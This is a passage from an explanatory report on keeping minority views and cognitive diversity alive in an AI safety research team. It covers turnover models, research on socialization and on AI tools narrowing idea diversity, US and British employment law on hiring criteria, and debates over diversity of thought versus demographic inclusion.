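A team can lose most of the people who hold a minority view within a few years, even if differences in who joins and who leaves are moderate. Suppose five members of a team of 20 think misuse is a greater danger than loss of control. Each year, 25% of those five and 10% of the other 15 leave, and 15% of the replacements hold the minority view.

In the first year, the team can expect to lose 1.25 people with the minority view and 1.5 others. About 0.41 of the 2.75 replacements will hold the minority view, so the expected number of people with that view falls from 5 to 4.2. It falls to 3.5 after two years and eventually settles near 1.3. These are averages, and in the long run the team would have nobody with the minority view about a quarter of the time.

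The table shows how the expected number changes under other assumptions.

| Scenario | After two years | After five years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rates | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 25% of replacements hold the minority view | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Minority leaves at 10% a year | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Both of these changes | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Everyone leaves at 25% a year | 4.1 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
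| Original rates, and 10% of the minority who stay change their minds each year | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

With these numbers, closing the gap in leaving rates preserves more of the minority than closing the gap in hiring does, although the team has to close both gaps to keep all five. The long-run ratio of minority to majority is the ratio among replacements multiplied by the majority's leaving rate and divided by the minority's. High turnover therefore does less damage if everyone leaves at the same rate, because the team ends up with the same mix as its replacements.

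The engineer is a minority of one in the manager's team of ten. If the engineer has a 25% chance of leaving each year, the chance of still being there after three years is 42%. If the yearly chance of leaving were 10%, it would be 73%.

### When people adopt the team's beliefs

Socialization, listed in the last row of the table, is the process by which newcomers take on an organization's beliefs and habits. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) uses a computer model to show how socialization can make individuals better informed while limiting what the organization learns.

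In the model, reality consists of 30 facts, each of which is either 1 or −1. For each fact, each of 50 people has either a belief or no opinion. The organization also has a "code" of accepted beliefs, which is empty at first. In every round, people who disagree with the code on a fact may adopt its belief. The code may also change to match the majority belief among people who are right about more facts than it is. Nobody observes reality directly. Eventually everyone agrees with the code, including on the facts it has wrong.

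The organization ended up knowing the most when the code learned quickly from people who were slow to adopt its beliefs, because they kept their own opinions long enough for the code to pick up the correct ones. A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a group who all learned at the mixture's average speed. Most of the gains from the mixture came from the slow learners, but the fast learners knew more until everyone agreed, so people have little personal incentive to be slow. An engineer who spends a year arguing with the nine may help the team but look less productive than a colleague who accepts its assumptions and starts work.

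March also simulated people leaving at random and being replaced by recruits with random beliefs. When socialization was fast, moderate turnover improved the code, even though recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced. When reality kept changing, the code's accuracy eventually fell to chance if nobody left, but stayed moderate with 10% turnover per round. In Schneider's theory, by contrast, unusual people leave and more typical people replace them. March notes that recruiting people whose beliefs are close to the code would greatly weaken the benefit of turnover.

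Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, extended the model and likewise found that a little turnover helps offset fast socialization. Letting people experiment with their beliefs also helped, as long as they didn't do it constantly.

These results are harder to apply to beliefs about AI risk, because the code learns only from people who are right more often than it is. An AI safety team can't yet tell who is right about whether an existential catastrophe will happen by 2100. But it can check predictions about next month's experiment, so it could learn from a dissenter's record on those. The model also treats every change of mind as conformity, but the engineer might change their mind because the nine have better evidence.

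### Using the same AI models

A team can also lose variety without anyone leaving or changing their beliefs, if its members all take ideas from the same source. *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch, 2025) reanalyzed experiments in which people did creative tasks with or without ChatGPT. People who used ChatGPT usually came up with more similar ideas. When the task was to invent a toy from a brick and a fan, nine people working separately with ChatGPT gave their toys the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

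Giving each researcher a different model may not help much. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river, and most of the rest to a weaver.

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Qianyue Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar narrowing across about 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but research that used AI covered an almost 5% narrower range of topics. Many of these scientists used AI to analyze data rather than to suggest ideas, so they may have chosen topics with plenty of data. The brainstorming experiments are closer to how a safety team might use a chatbot, but they involved short tasks and models that are now old.

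The manager could ask researchers to write down their own ideas before consulting a model. An economist who starts with a chatbot's list of research questions may never think of the questions an economist would ask.

### Screening for agreement with the mission

An AI safety organization may want everyone it hires to believe in its mission, but accounts conflict on how often this happens. Some members of the effective altruism movement complain that its institutions choose inexperienced people who share their values over outside experts, while some applicants report that employers test mainly their skills.

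There is a reasonable case for such screening. Employees whose values match their employer's tend to be more satisfied, mostly because they trust the organization and the people in it, and partly because they communicate more easily. *Consequences of Individuals' Fit at Work* (Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson, 2005) combined 172 studies and found that fit with an organization was much more closely related to satisfaction and commitment than to performance. Motivation could matter more in AI safety than in most jobs, because a researcher who thinks the risks are imaginary may have little reason to choose safety work over a better-paid job making AI more capable.

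*Field-Building and Deep Models*, an imagined dialogue between two people who want the field of AI alignment to grow, presents a coordination argument for shared understanding. One speaker says a new organization's founders make thousands of decisions based on a detailed understanding that outsiders lack, so the founders need to have at least 90% of that understanding in common. The speaker adds that even a web designer has to understand the goals well enough to know what visitors need. The other replies that the community hires too many people like itself, and that strong thinkers can work out many of the key ideas on their own.

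The argument against screening is that a question about the mission can also measure agreement with the team's opinions. In the example of 20 researchers, suppose an interview about the mission passes 80% of applicants with the majority view but only 40% of those with the minority view. The share of replacements with the minority view would fall from 15% to about 8%, and the long-run number of researchers who hold it would fall from 1.3 to 0.7. But if the dissenters who passed were committed enough to leave at the same 10% annual rate as everyone else, that number would settle at 1.6. Screening could preserve disagreement if it improves retention enough, though nobody seems to have tested whether it does.

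The two sides of the dialogue come closest to agreeing on people who understand the existing ideas thoroughly and still disagree. According to the first speaker, researchers at one alignment institute wanted such people more than extra help with their current work. The manager could select for them by asking applicants whether they want to prevent serious harm from AI, and separately which harm they consider most likely and how they would prevent it. Only the first question would test commitment to the mission. The engineer would pass that test, despite disagreeing with the nine about almost everything else.

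A commenter on the dialogue suggests that a field needs similar people within each organization and large differences between organizations. A comparable arrangement of knowledge did better in Gomez and Lazer's network model. The commenter's proposal would work only if organizations with different views can get funding and they read each other's work.

### Keeping differences in use

The simplest precaution is to collect people's judgments before they hear each other's. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students to estimate quantities, such as crime figures, several times each. When students could see others' estimates, their answers became more alike and they grew more confident, but the group became no more accurate. The students were strangers answering factual questions, with no arguments to learn from. A research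 team should still discuss its forecasts, but it can ask everyone to write one down first.

A lone dissenter may also benefit from an ally. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing others give a plainly wrong answer. They went along with a unanimous group about a third of the time, but only about a quarter as often when one other person gave the right answer. This result is a reason to consider hiring a second person who shares the engineer's concern, although disagreeing about AI risk is very different from judging lines.

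Asking one of the nine to argue the engineer's side is probably a poor substitute. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, found that groups produced more original ideas when someone really disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate.

People are also more likely to voice a disagreement if they have psychological safety, the belief that colleagues won't punish or embarrass them for speaking up. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety did more to learn, for example by discussing errors and asking for feedback, and teams that did more of this performed better. The study was not an experiment, so good performance may also have made people feel safer.

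Managers may affect who stays as well as who speaks. In *Do inclusive leaders help to reduce turnover in diverse groups?* (2009), Lisa Nishii and David Mayer studied departments of a supermarket chain and found that the link between demographic diversity and turnover was weakest where managers had good relationships with nearly everyone rather than with a favored few. Supermarket work has little in common with AI research, but a manager who discusses research plans over lunch with the same three people each week could easily make the engineer feel unwelcome.

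To choose among these measures, the manager needs to know how the team is losing variety. Repeating the belief questionnaire every year, and keeping the last answers of people who leave, would show how many dissenters resigned and how many changed their minds. The manager could then ask those who changed their minds why they did. If the engineer can name the experiment that persuaded them, the team has probably learned something from the disagreement. If they say only that they got tired of arguing, hiring another dissenter may not solve the problem.

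## What employment law allows an employer to select on

Hiring someone for the way they think means rejecting applicants who think differently, and employment law limits the grounds on which an employer can reject them. US enforcement has changed so much since April 2025 that older advice may mislead employers. British law has changed less, but it protects some beliefs that US federal law does not.

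### Intentional discrimination and disparate impact

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It applies to employers with at least 15 employees, so an organization made up of only the manager's team would be exempt. Many state laws cover smaller employers, and a separate federal law against race discrimination applies to employers of any size.

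Intentional discrimination means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. A manager who hires a woman because she is a woman, hoping she will think differently from her nine male colleagues, discriminates against the men who applied. The Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that members of majority groups do not have to meet a higher standard of proof. A federal appeals court held in *Massey v. Borough of Bergenfield* (2026) that a preference for diversity is not a legitimate reason for an employment decision.

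A neutral rule has a disparate impact when it excludes more of one group than another. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the company required a high school diploma or a passing score on general aptitude tests for its better jobs. Both requirements excluded more Black applicants than White ones, and neither was significantly related to doing the jobs well. The Supreme Court ruled against the company, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Court said that tests must measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

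Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. A claim now has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

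### The four-fifths rule

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose 100 men and 50 women take a test, and 30 men and 10 women pass. The pass rates are 30% and 20%, so the women's rate is about 67% of the men's, which is below the 80% threshold.

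With numbers this small, the rule is easily misleading. If two more women had passed, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80. A gap as large as the original would occur by chance about one time in five. Under the Guidelines, differences based on small numbers may not count as adverse impact. A single vacancy provides almost no evidence because only one person gets the job, but an organization that uses the same test for several years could accumulate enough results to support a claim.

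Selecting on a measure of thinking can also fail the rule. In the earlier invented example, 31% of women and 16% of men were unusually concerned about AI misuse. An employer that interviewed only these people would select men at about half the rate of women, and the men it rejected could bring a claim.

### What the executive order changed

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, on April 23, 2025. It told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, review pending cases and look for ways to challenge similar state laws. It did not change Title VII, which only Congress can amend, or stop applicants from suing.

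The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to close nearly all pending charges based only on unintentional discrimination by the end of September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). Workers would get letters allowing them to sue within 90 days. An Amazon driver challenged the policy, but a federal judge ruled that she lacked standing (Bloomberg Law, *EEOC Wins Dismissal of Amazon Worker's Disparate Impact Lawsuit*, 2025). A rejected applicant can therefore still bring a claim, but will probably have to pay for the investigation that the EEOC might once have done.

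The Justice Department went further on June 9, 2026, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The opinion argues that fear of liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race, and that the Constitution does not let the government encourage this. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because White firefighters had done better. The opinion would treat aptitude tests, knowledge tests and similar requirements as job-related unless they had no plausible connection to the job.

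The National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group, disagrees in *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion* (2026). It points out that statistics alone don't make an employer liable, because the employer can defend a practice that predicts who will do the job well. It also says the opinion affects only executive agencies, and that courts must still apply existing law. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) likewise says employers can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII and under state and local laws.

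The EEOC's regulatory agenda includes a proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, according to the law firm Ogletree, though the agenda itself does not change the law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Rescinding the guidelines would remove the official source of the four-fifths rule, but courts could still consider differences in selection rates, and the three steps in Title VII would remain. The manager should therefore prepare to justify a test to a court, under the stricter standard, rather than to the current administration.

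### Neutral criteria used as proxies

The Justice Department's July 2025 guidance for recipients of federal funding warns against intentionally discriminating by using a neutral criterion as a substitute for a protected characteristic. Its examples include "lived experience", "cultural competence" and recruiting in places chosen for their demographics. Under the guidance, such a criterion is unlawful if the employer uses it to favor or disadvantage a protected group.

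The DOJ guidance is not binding, as Debevoise's *Key Takeaways* (2025) notes, and it is addressed to organizations that receive federal money. But Morrison Foerster's *Understanding DOJ’s New Guidance on Unlawful Discriminatory Practices* says that recipients could lose their grants for engaging in the practices the guidance lists. A university laboratory with federal funding therefore has more reason to worry than a charity funded by private donors, though Title VII's ban on intentional discrimination applies to both if they are large enough.

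The legality of a hiring criterion depends on why the employer chose it. A team that tests whether AI models answer dangerous requests in Yoruba can reasonably require a Yoruba speaker. But if the job involves no Yoruba and the manager's emails show that the aim was to hire a Nigerian, the same requirement is evidence of national origin discrimination.

No court seems to have ruled on how the guidance treats proxies in a private employer's hiring. In an earlier case, a federal appeals court upheld a neutral admissions policy at a selective public high school in Virginia. Opponents had called the policy a proxy for race, and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2024. The Office of Legal Counsel agrees with the opponents, arguing that a neutral action meant to alter racial balance is intentional discrimination.

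Employers have also lost some protection for openly favoring a group. In mid-2026 the EEOC withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains that employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on those guidelines in good faith.

### The British equivalents

The Equality Act 2010 applies to employers of any size in England, Scotland and Wales. It distinguishes direct discrimination, which an employer usually cannot justify, from indirect discrimination, which an employer can justify as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. In *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2012), an employer required a law degree for its top grade of legal adviser. The UK Supreme Court held that this put a man close to retirement at a disadvantage because of his age, and sent the case back to a tribunal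 to decide whether the requirement was justified. A manager who insists on an economics degree could face a similar claim from someone who learned economics at work.

Unlike Title VII, the Act lets an employer use a protected characteristic as a tie-breaker. If two candidates are equally qualified, the employer may choose the one from an underrepresented group, as long as this is proportionate and not an automatic policy. Cheshire Police tried to extend this by treating all 127 candidates who had passed its selection process as equally qualified. In 2019 an employment tribunal ruled in favor of Matthew Furlong, a White heterosexual man whom the force had rejected. An employer can't set a low minimum standard, treat everyone who meets it as equally qualified and then choose among them by ethnicity, though it could choose by work history if it can justify any resulting disadvantage to a protected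 group.

### When a questionnaire is a medical examination

The Americans with Disabilities Act prohibits medical examinations before a job offer. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a chain of rental stores made employees who wanted promotion take tests that included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which psychologists use to help diagnose mental illness. The company said it wanted to measure personality, and it did not have a psychologist interpret the answers. The appeals court still ruled that the MMPI was a medical examination, because it was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness and could harm the job prospects of people with a mental illness.

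Whether a test is lawful depends partly on what it can reveal, as well as on what the employer wants to learn. A questionnaire about whether someone likes detailed plans is probably not a medical examination. A detailed test of anxiety and low mood would be much closer to one, even if the employer called it a measure of cognitive diversity. Asking applicants before a job offer whether they are autistic, in the hope of hiring someone who thinks differently, would be an unlawful question about disability. British law also restricts health questions at that stage.

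Even a non-medical test can put disabled applicants at a disadvantage. In *Government Legal Service v Brookes* (2017), an applicant with Asperger's syndrome asked to give short written answers instead of taking a multiple-choice test of judgment. The employer refused, and she failed the test. The tribunal found that the employer had discriminated against her, and the employer lost its appeal. An employer that uses standardized tests to find people who think differently could end up excluding some of them.

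### Political opinions and philosophical beliefs

US federal law does not generally stop a private employer from rejecting applicants for their political opinions. The constitutional right to free speech restrains the government, not private employers. It was at issue, for example, in the dispute over the government's demand that Harvard audit viewpoints. Title VII's protection of religion can cover moral beliefs held as strongly as religious faith, but not ordinary political or economic views.

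State and local protection varies widely. The last column of the table is analysis rather than case law, because no reported case seems to have decided whether any of these laws covers a question about AI risk.

| Place | What the law protects | Would it cover the view that governments should license AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Political activities and affiliations, including support for a cause | Possibly, if the applicant has campaigned for it |
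| New York State | Off-duty campaigning, fundraising and running for office | Not the opinion alone |
| Washington, DC | Political party affiliation | Probably not |
| Seattle | Political ideology, including beliefs about what government should do | Probably |
| England, Scotland and Wales | Religious and philosophical belief | Only if it is part of a deeper belief |

The British test comes from *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009). Tim Nicholson, head of sustainability at a property company, said that it had made him redundant because of his beliefs about climate change. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a philosophical belief must:

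- be genuinely held;
- be a belief and not an opinion based on the information now available;
- concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behavior;
- be cogent, serious, cohesive and important;
- be worthy of respect in a democratic society, and compatible with human dignity and other people's rights.

Nicholson believed that humanity was heading toward catastrophic climate change and that everyone had a moral duty to help prevent it. The tribunal held that the law could protect such a belief, even though it drew on science. An equivalent belief about catastrophe from AI would seem to have a good chance of meeting the same test. The Act also protects people who lack a belief, so an applicant who rejected the belief about AI could be protected too.

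An applicant who gives a 60% chance that AI will outperform human scientists by 2035, and would revise that estimate after the next major model release, seems to have an opinion based on current information rather than a conviction. In *McClintock v Department of Constitutional Affairs* (2007), a magistrate objected to placing children with same-sex couples because he thought there was too little evidence about the effects. The appeal tribunal decided that this was not a protected belief. By that reasoning, a researcher who readily changes their mind may have less protection than one with a settled conviction.

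If a belief is protected, it would be direct discrimination for a British employer to reject the engineer for disagreeing with the nine, or to reject another applicant for agreeing with them. The Act has an exception for jobs that genuinely require a particular belief, and a related one for organizations with an ethos based on a belief. An AI safety charity might argue that its researchers must care about preventing catastrophe, but it would find it much harder to argue that the tenth researcher must think misuse is the main danger.

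The manager can reduce the risk by marking applicants on how well they reason, not on what they conclude. For example, a critique of the team's research plan can earn a good mark whatever the applicant believes about extinction.

### Which measures are easiest to justify

No court has compared the four measures of cognitive diversity, so the following ranking is a judgment about how easily an employer could show that each is job-related.

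| Rank | Measure | Best justification | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Functional background | The job includes work the applicant has done | Long experience requirements can disadvantage younger applicants |
| 2 | Disciplinary training | The job needs knowledge of that subject | A degree requirement can exclude people who have the knowledge |
| 3 | Beliefs about AI risk | The job involves judging those risks | Some beliefs are protected, especially in Britain |
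| 4 | Cognitive style | The job needs someone who works in that way | Little evidence links the scores to performance in research jobs |

An employer has to justify each criterion for the particular job. Experience investigating accidents is easy to defend as a criterion if the new researcher will investigate AI failures, but much harder to defend if the manager only wants the team to have more varied résumés. The manager should write down which tasks require the experience the team lacks before advertising the job.

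Beliefs rank above style because questions about AI risk are closer to a safety researcher's work than questions about whether someone likes lists and plans. In Britain, however, a protected belief's relevance to the job may not be enough to justify rejecting someone for it.

A cognitive-style questionnaire comes closest to measuring the person in the abstract, which the Supreme Court warned against in *Griggs*. If the team needs a planner, the manager could ask finalists to plan an experiment and have two researchers mark the plans. This would test a sample of the job itself, so it would be much easier to defend than a questionnaire score showing that a candidate likes to plan.

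## Objections to "diversity of thought" as a replacement for demographic inclusion

Some researchers think organizations should look directly for differences in knowledge and beliefs instead of counting demographic groups. Critics suspect that "diversity of thought" can become an excuse to keep hiring the same kinds of people.

### The case for selecting on thinking

If an employer wants better reasoning, it should select for the differences that affect reasoning. *The Epistemic Significance of Diversity* (Rolin, 2019) counts a research group as cognitively diverse if, for instance, its members work in different ways, see their subject differently or can draw on different evidence. A man and a woman who trained in the same laboratory may be alike in all these respects, while two men from different fields may differ in all of them. An employer that can measure such differences has little reason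 to use demographic characteristics as a proxy. People who hold this view can also oppose discrimination as wrong in itself.

The best-known version of the argument within science is about politics. Duarte, Crawford and colleagues argued in *Political diversity will improve social psychological science* (2015) that social psychology had lost almost all its conservatives and that this had harmed its research. In an anonymous survey of 292 social psychologists, 85% called themselves liberal and 6% conservative, while in the United States conservatives outnumbered liberals by about two to one.

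Duarte and colleagues think that this imbalance lets political assumptions into research unnoticed. In one study of "denial of environmental realities", for example, agreeing that the Earth has plenty of natural resources "if we just learn how to develop them" counted as denial. Nobody can show that statement to be false without first defining "plenty", so agreeing with it expresses an attitude rather than denying a fact. Duarte and colleagues expect a more politically varied field to have more people ready to question such a measure.

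Peer review may not catch these problems if the reviewers share the same politics. In a 1975 experiment, psychologists reviewed a manuscript comparing the mental health of left-wing student activists with that of other students. Its two versions had identical methods and analyses but different results. The more liberal reviewers judged the manuscript more publishable, and its statistics better, when the activists came out healthier. The less liberal reviewers showed no such bias.

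Duarte and colleagues accept that demographic diversity has benefits, such as counteracting discrimination, but see little direct connection between those benefits and the validity of research. They suggest that a field seeking varied viewpoints may do better to select for them directly.

Duarte and colleagues have stronger evidence for the problem than for the solution. They cite reviews in which viewpoint diversity had larger and more consistent benefits than demographic diversity. But the meta-analysis by Wallrich and colleagues found hardly any difference between the two, though it did not isolate political views. Duarte and colleagues also cite a 1965 experiment in which pairs of one liberal and one conservative found more creative solutions than like-minded pairs. However, one of the problems was how to pay for a half-built church, which is a very different task from designing a study.

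Political identity is itself a proxy for how someone thinks, since a conservative psychologist might have written the same questionnaire about the environment and a careful liberal might have rejected it. An employer that followed the argument consistently would ask applicants of any politics to criticize the questionnaire. The argument also applies mainly to a whole field. Duarte and colleagues say that political uniformity doesn't threaten most individual studies, so a small team whose members vote alike may do good work if outsiders with other views check it.

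### Definitions broad enough to include everyone

Many organizations define diversity so broadly that almost any workforce qualifies. Plaut, Cheryan and Stevens, in *New Frontiers in Diversity Research*, quote a Hewlett-Packard definition that starts with characteristics such as sex, nationality and ethnicity but ends with "all the other unique differences that make each of us who we are". A company could reject every Black applicant and still meet that standard, because any two employees differ in some way.

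Unzueta, Knowles and Ho (2012), in *Diversity Is What You Want It to Be*, tested whether people take advantage of this vagueness. About 300 people, mostly students and staff at the University of California, Los Angeles, each saw a company profile that gave the number of employees in four racial groups and in four occupations, such as engineering and accounting. Depending on the profile, the workforce was either mostly White or racially mixed, and either mostly engineers or evenly spread across the occupations. Participants then judged whether the company was diverse and whether it needed affirmative action.

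The answers depended on social dominance orientation, which is how much a person favors hierarchy between groups. People at both ends of the scale chose the definition of diversity that suited the policy they already preferred. Those who scored high tended to call the mostly White company diverse if its occupations were mixed, and to say that it didn't need affirmative action for race. When a company was racially mixed, egalitarian people were more likely to count its lack of occupational variety against it, which let them go on supporting affirmative action there.

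The participants judged a profile and didn't make real hires, so the experiment doesn't show how often employers do this. A research team can still apply the finding by reporting work history and ethnicity separately, which gives its members less room to present one as the other. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Ever-Expanding Definition of “Diversity”*, Unzueta similarly advises companies that want a racially diverse workforce to talk about race.

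Kirby, Russell Pascual and Hildebrand (2023) distinguish broad definitions of diversity that add characteristics such as personality to the demographic ones from those that leave out disadvantaged groups altogether. In *Who counts as diverse?*, Zhang and Kirby (2024) report that non-demographic characteristics appeared more in the diversity statements of the 250 largest Fortune companies in 2020 than in 2014.

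Zhang and Kirby asked 498 White students at an American university which of 21 groups should count toward diversity. Nine were disadvantaged groups, such as Black people and people with physical disabilities. Another nine were non-demographic, such as introverts, night owls and mathematical thinkers. The last three were White people, Christians and conservatives.

| Type of group | Average number included | Correlation with support for group hierarchy | Correlation with wanting to play down race |
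|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged | 8.3 of 9 | −0.31 | −0.30 |
| Non-demographic | 5.6 of 9 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| White, Christian or conservative | 2.2 of 3 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

Students who favored hierarchy left more of the disadvantaged groups out of their definition of diversity, but they were no more likely than others to include introverts and night owls. Zhang and Kirby argue for an indirect link, in which students who favor hierarchy tend to play down race, and students who play down race tend to define diversity more broadly. Students who included more non-demographic groups also tended to include more disadvantaged ones (a correlation of 0.35), so a broad definition did not usually replace a demographic one, though some students may have ticked "include" for everything. The analysis was also exploratory, because Zhang and Kirby had planned an experiment on how students react to news of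 demographic change, and turned to these correlations after it showed an unexpected effect on one measure and none on the other two.

Lee Jussim, a co-author of the paper on political diversity, rejects the idea that anyone has broadened the term. In the newsletter Unsafe Science, Jussim argues that the broad meaning came first and that activists narrowed it. In the 1978 *Bakke* case on university admissions, the US Supreme Court's main opinion on diversity called ethnic origin only one element of it. In 2003 the Court noted with approval that a law school also valued applicants who had lived abroad or overcome hardship. (It ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023.)

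Jussim also quotes critics who say that vague language can hide demographic aims. A research program at the US National Institutes of Health asked grant applicants for a plan to enhance "diverse perspectives". These critics say the phrase referred to who was on the project, regardless of their scientific perspectives. The history doesn't show whether a particular company uses a broad definition to avoid talking about race, but it suggests that either side can exploit an undefined term.

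### Interviewers who hire people like themselves

An employer that wants varied thinking but cannot measure it leaves the decision to interviewers' impressions. For *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), the sociologist Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 people involved in hiring at elite law firms, investment banks and consultancies, and observed one firm's recruitment. She found that employers wanted competent people who were also similar to themselves in their leisure pursuits, experiences and how they presented themselves. Concerns about shared culture often outweighed concerns about productivity alone. Chief Learning Officer's *Playmates vs. Professionals* reports that over 70% of the law-firm evaluators named fit as their most important criterion.

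Telling interviewers to look for people who think differently may not stop them from favoring candidates who share their interests. Suppose two finalists hold equally unusual opinions. The interviewer spends ten minutes talking about rowing with one of them, then describes that finalist's ideas as original and the other's as confused. The employer appears to have hired for diversity of thought, but the choice was decided by a shared interest in rowing. Because some hobbies are expensive, favoring people with shared hobbies can also unintentionally exclude candidates from poorer families.

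The firms Rivera studied recruited from elite universities and assumed that the students had the basic skills, according to Bruce Bower in *Science News*. That left plenty of room for judgments of fit. A research team that scores work samples leaves less room for such judgments, although a team of ten who work together every day may care even more about getting along.

People who favor cognitive criteria can accept this objection, because it applies to unmeasured criteria. A structured interview would leave less room for talk about rowing. Bower writes that Rivera set out to study the effects of sex and race, and found that cultural ties between applicants and interviewers mattered most. A firm could meet a target for hiring women and still favor applicants with those ties, so counting demographic groups would not have solved the problem.

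### Fairness without a performance benefit

A qualified applicant has a claim to fair consideration whether or not hiring them would improve the team's work. An employer wouldn't be entitled to turn women away even if a study found that mixed teams published 2% fewer papers, and the opposite finding wouldn't strengthen women's claim to fair consideration.

Many organizations defend diversity by citing its results. The business professor Robin Ely, quoted by the World Economic Forum (2021), says that no scientific study has shown a direct causal link between workplace diversity and profit. Brennan (2023), in *The Diversity, Equity and Inclusion Dilemma*, argues that the business and justice arguments for diversity are in tension, so a company can't simply add one to the other.

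The business argument may also put off the people it is meant to attract. In *The Business Case for Diversity Backfires*, Georgeac and Rattan (2023) first used an algorithm to classify the diversity statements of 410 Fortune 500 companies. The companies argued that diversity improves performance (the "business case") far more often than they argued that it is the right thing to do (the "fairness case").

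They then ran five experiments in which people read one kind of statement or the other and said how much they expected to belong at the organization:

- Among 151 LGBTQ+ professionals, those who read the business case expected to belong less, and so found the organization less attractive.
- A study of 371 people looking for jobs in science and technology found the same effect among women but not among men.
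- Another 509 women in those fields gave similar answers, and their worry about stereotyping helped explain why.
- African American students, in a study of 480 people, expected to belong less after reading the business case than after reading either the fairness case or a neutral text.
- A final study of 1,019 people repeated that result with only a minimal change in wording.

Georgeac and Rattan attribute the effect to "social identity threat", which Rattan described in an interview with Time as the worry that others will judge you through stereotypes about your group. A woman who reads that women bring fresh ideas may wonder whether her colleagues will expect "female" ideas from her.

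These experiments measured what people expected after reading a short text. Applicants to a small research team can talk to its members, and one conversation might matter more than the wording of an advertisement. But there is similar evidence from universities. Princeton SPIA (2021) describes eight studies with 1,200 participants, in which admissions staff and the parents of Black students expected Black students to do worse at universities that justified diversity by its educational benefits. The paper it summarizes, *How university diversity rationales inform student preferences and outcomes* (2021), notes that universities mostly used this justification to defend race-conscious policies in court.

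The results are a reason not to promise that varied staff will produce better work, and at least as strong a reason not to use demographic targets to get varied thinking. Such targets assume that a person's group reveals how they think. That assumption is unproven, which makes demographic characteristics a poor proxy, and it invites colleagues to treat a new member as a representative of a group. Advertising for a specific missing skill avoids the stereotype, although it doesn't reassure applicants that they will get a fair hearing.

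### Knowledge that comes from social position

Standpoint theory is the strongest reason to think that hiring by training and measured beliefs would miss something. According to the philosopher Kristen Intemann, quoted in Concept Cartography's *epistemic advantage thesis*, the theory's central claim is that the standpoints of marginalized or oppressed groups have an advantage in knowledge, at least in some contexts. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* describes a "double vision" that people at the margins can have. For example, a live-in housekeeper knows what the work is like and also has to understand how her employers see the household in order to keep her job, whereas they can manage without knowing her side of it.

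The theory holds that people's social position affects what they experience, and so what they are likely to know. A researcher who has lived on welfare benefits might notice that a survey question about monthly income makes no sense to people whose payments arrive irregularly. The theory also holds that a standpoint has to be achieved. Members of a group gain one by reflecting on how their society works, often with others in the same position, rather than automatically through membership.

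Jeong (2024) separates two causal claims that arguments for including more women or socially subordinated people in science often leave implicit. The first is that demographic diversity leads to more varied thinking, which leads to scientific progress. The second is that being in a subordinate position makes people better able to investigate. These claims can lead to different hiring decisions. If the benefit comes from variety, an all-women team could gain from hiring a man. If it comes from social position, the team might do better to hire another woman, at least for research on subjects where that position matters. Jeong finds that existing work defines the second claim very ambiguously, which makes it hard to test.

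A supporter of cognitive criteria could reply that if a standpoint has to be achieved, group membership alone doesn't show that an applicant has achieved it. Expecting an insight from every applicant who has been poor would be another stereotype. The employer could instead give every applicant the survey and ask what is wrong with it. The researcher who had lived on benefits would probably do well, and so might someone who had spent years interviewing claimants.

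This reply works only if the examiner can recognize a good answer. An examiner who has always had a monthly salary may think the point about irregular payments is trivial. The employer could ask people who receive benefits to help with the marking, but it would first have to realize that it needed them. Scott Page's argument for recruiting from varied backgrounds is strongest in this situation.

### Three aims and their measures

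Much of the disagreement comes from treating three aims as one. An employer may want better research, fair access to its jobs, or public legitimacy, meaning that the people affected by its work accept its right to do it.

| Aim | What to measure | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Better research | Relevant differences in knowledge, style or beliefs, and whether they improve the work | The number of demographic groups on the team |
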